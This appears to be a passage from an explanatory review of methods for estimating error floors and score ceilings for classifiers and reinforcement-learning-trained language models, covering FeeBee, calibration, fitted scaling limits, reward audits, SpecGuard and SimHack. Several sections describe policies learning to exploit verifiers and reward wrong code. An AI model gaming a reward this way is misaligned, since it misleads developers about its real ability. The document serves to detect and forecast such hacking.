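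The original floor is still unknown, but it must lie between zero and the error of the best known model. For CIFAR-10, that model had an error of 0.5%. If FeeBee replaces half of the labels, the new floor must be between 45% and 45.25%, so an estimate of 40% is too low. FeeBee repeats this at ten noise levels and adds up how far the estimates fall outside the possible range. Renggli and colleagues used it to test seven estimators on three image and three text datasets. Every estimator needed features from an existing network to work on these data.

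FeeBee's test is less precise when the best known model has a high error. On YELP, a set of restaurant and business reviews with five possible ratings, the best model had an error of 27.8%. With half of the labels replaced, the error floor could be anywhere between 40% and 54%, so FeeBee can't penalize an estimator for any value in that range.

FeeBee also tests only one kind of noise, labels flipped at random throughout the data. Wheat and colleagues distinguish this from classes that overlap, as happens when measurements are imprecise. Both can produce the same error floor, but an estimator may handle them differently, so a good FeeBee score is weaker evidence about ceilings that come from imprecise measurements.

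Ushio and colleagues used FeeBee to compare ways of calibrating raters' probabilities on six datasets. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probabilities, were among the best methods on most of the datasets. Platt scaling did well even though the data don't fit its assumptions, and nobody has yet explained why. Another common method, beta calibration, had errors more than 30 times as large as isotonic calibration's on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. A developer who picks a calibration method without testing it could get a badly wrong ceiling.

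### What a scaling curve levels off at

Developers of language models more often estimate limits by extrapolation. They train models of increasing size on increasing amounts of data and fit a curve of the form

loss = irreducible loss + a part that shrinks with model size + a part that shrinks with data.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) equates the irreducible loss with the uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known. It divides the resulting gap from perfect performance into a part that more context could remove and a part it could not. In the hospital example, the best log loss is 0.50 nats without the blood test and 0.13 with it, so at least 0.37 nats of the original floor came from missing information. For creative writing, some uncertainty would remain whatever the prompt contained, because readers disagree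 about what is good.

As evidence, Majumdar compares public benchmarks. Leading models' scores have clustered well below the maximum on many writing benchmarks, but where they have clustered on mathematics benchmarks, they are near the maximum. This fits the theory, but scores can also cluster because current models share a weakness or the grading is faulty.

The same problem affects any fitted limit. If a hospital's model never uses the blood test result, its loss will approach 0.50 nats as it trains on more patients, and the fitted curve will level off there, even though the true floor is 0.13 nats. The fit would accurately describe how far more data can improve this model, but it would be a poor estimate of the noise ceiling.

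Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *SC3*, found such a gap in predictions of how well chemicals dissolve. They measured the noise directly, using 481 chemical-solvent pairs with measurements from more than one source. The average disagreement was 0.106 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.3. Earlier researchers had used a figure of 0.6 to 0.8, a factor of four to six. Ramani and colleagues attribute that higher figure to the worst disagreements. The best of 31 models had an error of about 0.5, roughly five times the new floor, but by the old figure it would already have seemed to be at the limit.

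Curves fitted to the models' errors levelled off well above the measured noise. The researchers concluded that the way the models represented molecules was limiting their accuracy, so more data of the same kind would not close the gap. Training first on about a million related quantum-chemistry calculations closed part of it, which supports this explanation. Repeated measurements would not reveal an error that all the laboratories share, because it would not make their results disagree.

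### Fitted limits in reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit a similar curve to reinforcement learning. They model the share of correct answers to held-out questions, R, as a function of the computing power used, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the upper limit, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises. For example, with a starting score of 20%, a limit of 60% and B = 1, the model scores 40% at C_mid and 56% at nine times that compute.

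Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an eight-billion-parameter model and estimated a limit of 64.5%. The score then followed the predicted curve up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Three shorter runs with identical settings gave limits within about 1.5 percentage points of each other, so the researchers use a margin of two points when comparing methods.

But changes in method moved the limit by much more than that. Computing one step at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Larger batches, longer responses, a larger model and a different training objective also raised it. None of these changes affected the questions or the answer key, so the noise ceiling stayed the same. A developer who took 52% as the noise ceiling would have underestimated it, because rounding error was lowering the limit.

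The estimate also depends on the type of curve fitted. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the form commonly used for pretraining, to the same run and got a limit of 100%. When they left out the earliest data, the limit fell to 74%, while their own curve gave 64.5% both times. They prefer their curve because its estimate was stable and its prediction matched the rest of the run.

Many training runs are too short to reveal a limit. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), scores usually level off only late in training, beyond most developers' budgets. The paper compares Khatri and colleagues' curve, which has a limit, with one that rises steadily with the logarithm of computing power and has none. Both fitted the observed scores almost perfectly. If two such curves fit equally well, the data don't show where the limit is. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the computing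 power in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning.

A fitted limit can also be higher than the score a model can reach without exploiting the verifier. The curve is fitted to the measured reward, so if the policy is learning to exploit the verifier, the extrapolation includes the rewards it will earn that way. A forecast score of 90% therefore doesn't show that 90% of the answers can be right.

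### Checking the reward before training

Developers can also examine the reward itself before training. These checks find faults or forecast hacking, but they don't estimate a ceiling.

Zhang tested whether a small audit could predict which programming tasks would reward wrong code. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed additional ones. The ranking of tasks by this count had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking by the amount of such code rewarded during training, or 0.79 after adjusting for task difficulty. On tasks the audit flagged, the share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests was 43.8 percentage points higher than on the others.

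The audit can succeed where the training record alone cannot, because the additional tests provide outside information about which programs are wrong. But it requires those better tests, and any mistakes in them carry over into its results. It also predicts only where wrong code will earn reward, not how much harm this will do. In Zhang's experiment, the leaks had no measurable effect on ability. The audit can also miss errors that are rare before training, which reinforcement learning could later make common. Sixteen samples have an 81% chance of revealing an error that the model makes 10% of the time, but only a 15% chance if the model makes it 1% of the time.

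A different fault occurs when a task's tests contradict its description. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes a system that tries to prove such contradictions. One language model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a precise specification in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A second model translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects the specification to the translated tests. Lean then checks whether a program that follows the specification must fail a test. Translating the task faithfully is harder than the proof, which is simple if, for example, the specification requires a result of 2 and a test requires 3.

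In trials with several models on SWE-bench tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, the system detected up to 72.8% of the contradictions and proved up to 51.1%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrongly reported no conflict on 8.1% of the corrupted tasks and gave no verdict on 34.9%. The same model missed 39.8% when simply asked whether each task was consistent.

A proof in Lean shows that the two translations conflict, but the translations may be wrong. When Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 proofs by hand, they found 52 faithful to the original task. The system also reported a conflict on 6.0% of the uncorrupted tasks, compared with 2.3% for the model's direct judgment. If 100 of 1,000 tasks were contradictory, then at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates the system would flag about 57 of them and 54 of the sound ones, so a person would have to check every flag. Some of the conflicts reported on uncorrupted tasks may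 be real, however, because OpenAI's audit found many flawed tests in the original benchmark.

Accidental contradictions were harder to detect. Biyani and Dvijotham collected 22 from recent software projects, and the system reported nine conflicts and proved eight. Every proven contradiction lowers the best honest score, but a task may be unsolvable even if the system finds no contradiction in it. If the system proves that 50 of 1,000 tasks are contradictory, the honest ceiling is at most 95% and could be much lower.

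### Forecasting when hacking takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, forecast when a policy will start to exploit a known flaw. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the responses hack the reward. Their simulator gives each training question probabilities of producing a correct response, a hack or something else. At each step, it draws a batch of simulated responses and adjusts the probabilities for all the questions, using rules learned from earlier training runs. Repeating the simulation many times gives a range of possible onsets.

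They fitted it to ten runs of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, then made predictions for eight untried training plans with a four-billion-parameter version. The tasks were programming problems with deliberate loopholes. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3%, or about 23 steps for an onset at step 200. The predicted order of the eight plans correlated at 0.85 with the actual order.

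Running each plan five times predicted further runs less accurately than the simulator did, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67. The onset varies by chance between runs of the same plan, so five runs give only a rough estimate of the median, while the simulator can easily repeat a plan 100 times.

How often a model hacked before training was not enough to predict when hacking would take off. In some cases, the model that hacked more at first took longer to reach a 50% hacking rate. Presenting easy questions before hard ones made hacking take off earlier, as did sampling more responses per question. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to find a question order that let the policy train almost twice as long before hacking took over. The loopholes stayed the same, so a flaw in the reward doesn't by itself determine when gaming begins.

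The method requires earlier runs on the same questions and a reliable way to detect the hack, so it can't forecast an exploit that nobody has recognized. Deng and colleagues tested it on two small models and two loopholes. The method predicts when hacking will become common but doesn't estimate the best honest score, so a developer who wants to set a target still has to estimate the ceiling separately.

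### Setting a target

Suppose a developer is training a two-class classifier and has 2,000 items, each with five raters' votes and one recorded label. The developer calculates the floor in two ways. Raw vote shares give 17%, which is probably too low because there are only five raters. Isotonic calibration gives 21%, which may be too high if the raters overlooked something in the items. So the ceiling is probably between 79% and 83%. Recalculating both figures on many random resamples of the items shows how much they vary by chance. If that widens the range by two points on each side, the interval is 77% to 85%.

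A sensible target lies inside this interval, perhaps at 80%. With a target of 85%, the developer might keep training or trying new models long after real improvement had stopped. A target that is too low does less harm, because the developer can raise it if the score on new items is still improving.

Suppose the finished model scores 88% on 1,000 new items. If its true accuracy were 85%, the top of the interval, the standard error would be 1.1 points, so the score is more than 2.5 standard errors above that. Luck is an unlikely explanation if the developer tested only one model. If the model was the best of 100 tested, luck could easily explain the score, and the developer should test the model again on other new items. If the score stays near 88%, the developer should look for leaked answers, useful inputs that the raters lacked, and labelling errors that the model has learned to reproduce.

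For reinforcement learning, the developer needs to know how many tasks have an honest solution and how often the verifier is wrong. If a perfect policy solves every solvable task, the formula for expected measured reward becomes

(1 − b)s + a(1 − s),

where s is the share of solvable tasks, and b and a are still the verifier's false-negative and false-positive rates.

Suppose experts examine 200 randomly chosen tasks and find 180 solvable. They also test the verifier on 200 correct and 200 wrong responses, and it rejects 5% of the correct ones and accepts 2% of the wrong ones. The estimated ceiling is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1, or about 86%. The samples are small, so the 95% interval is about 81% to 90%, and 84% would be a reasonable target. Before training, the developer can also use these checks to repair the verifier and remove unsolvable tasks, then estimate the ceiling again.

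The verifier's error rates can change as the policy changes its responses, so a score above 90% is a reason to measure them again. If the policy has learned to write answers in a form that the verifier never wrongly rejects, b falls to zero and the estimated ceiling rises to about 90%, or 94% at the top of its interval. A score of 97% would exceed even that, and the developer should then read the accepted responses, starting with those to the 20 tasks that the experts judged unsolvable.
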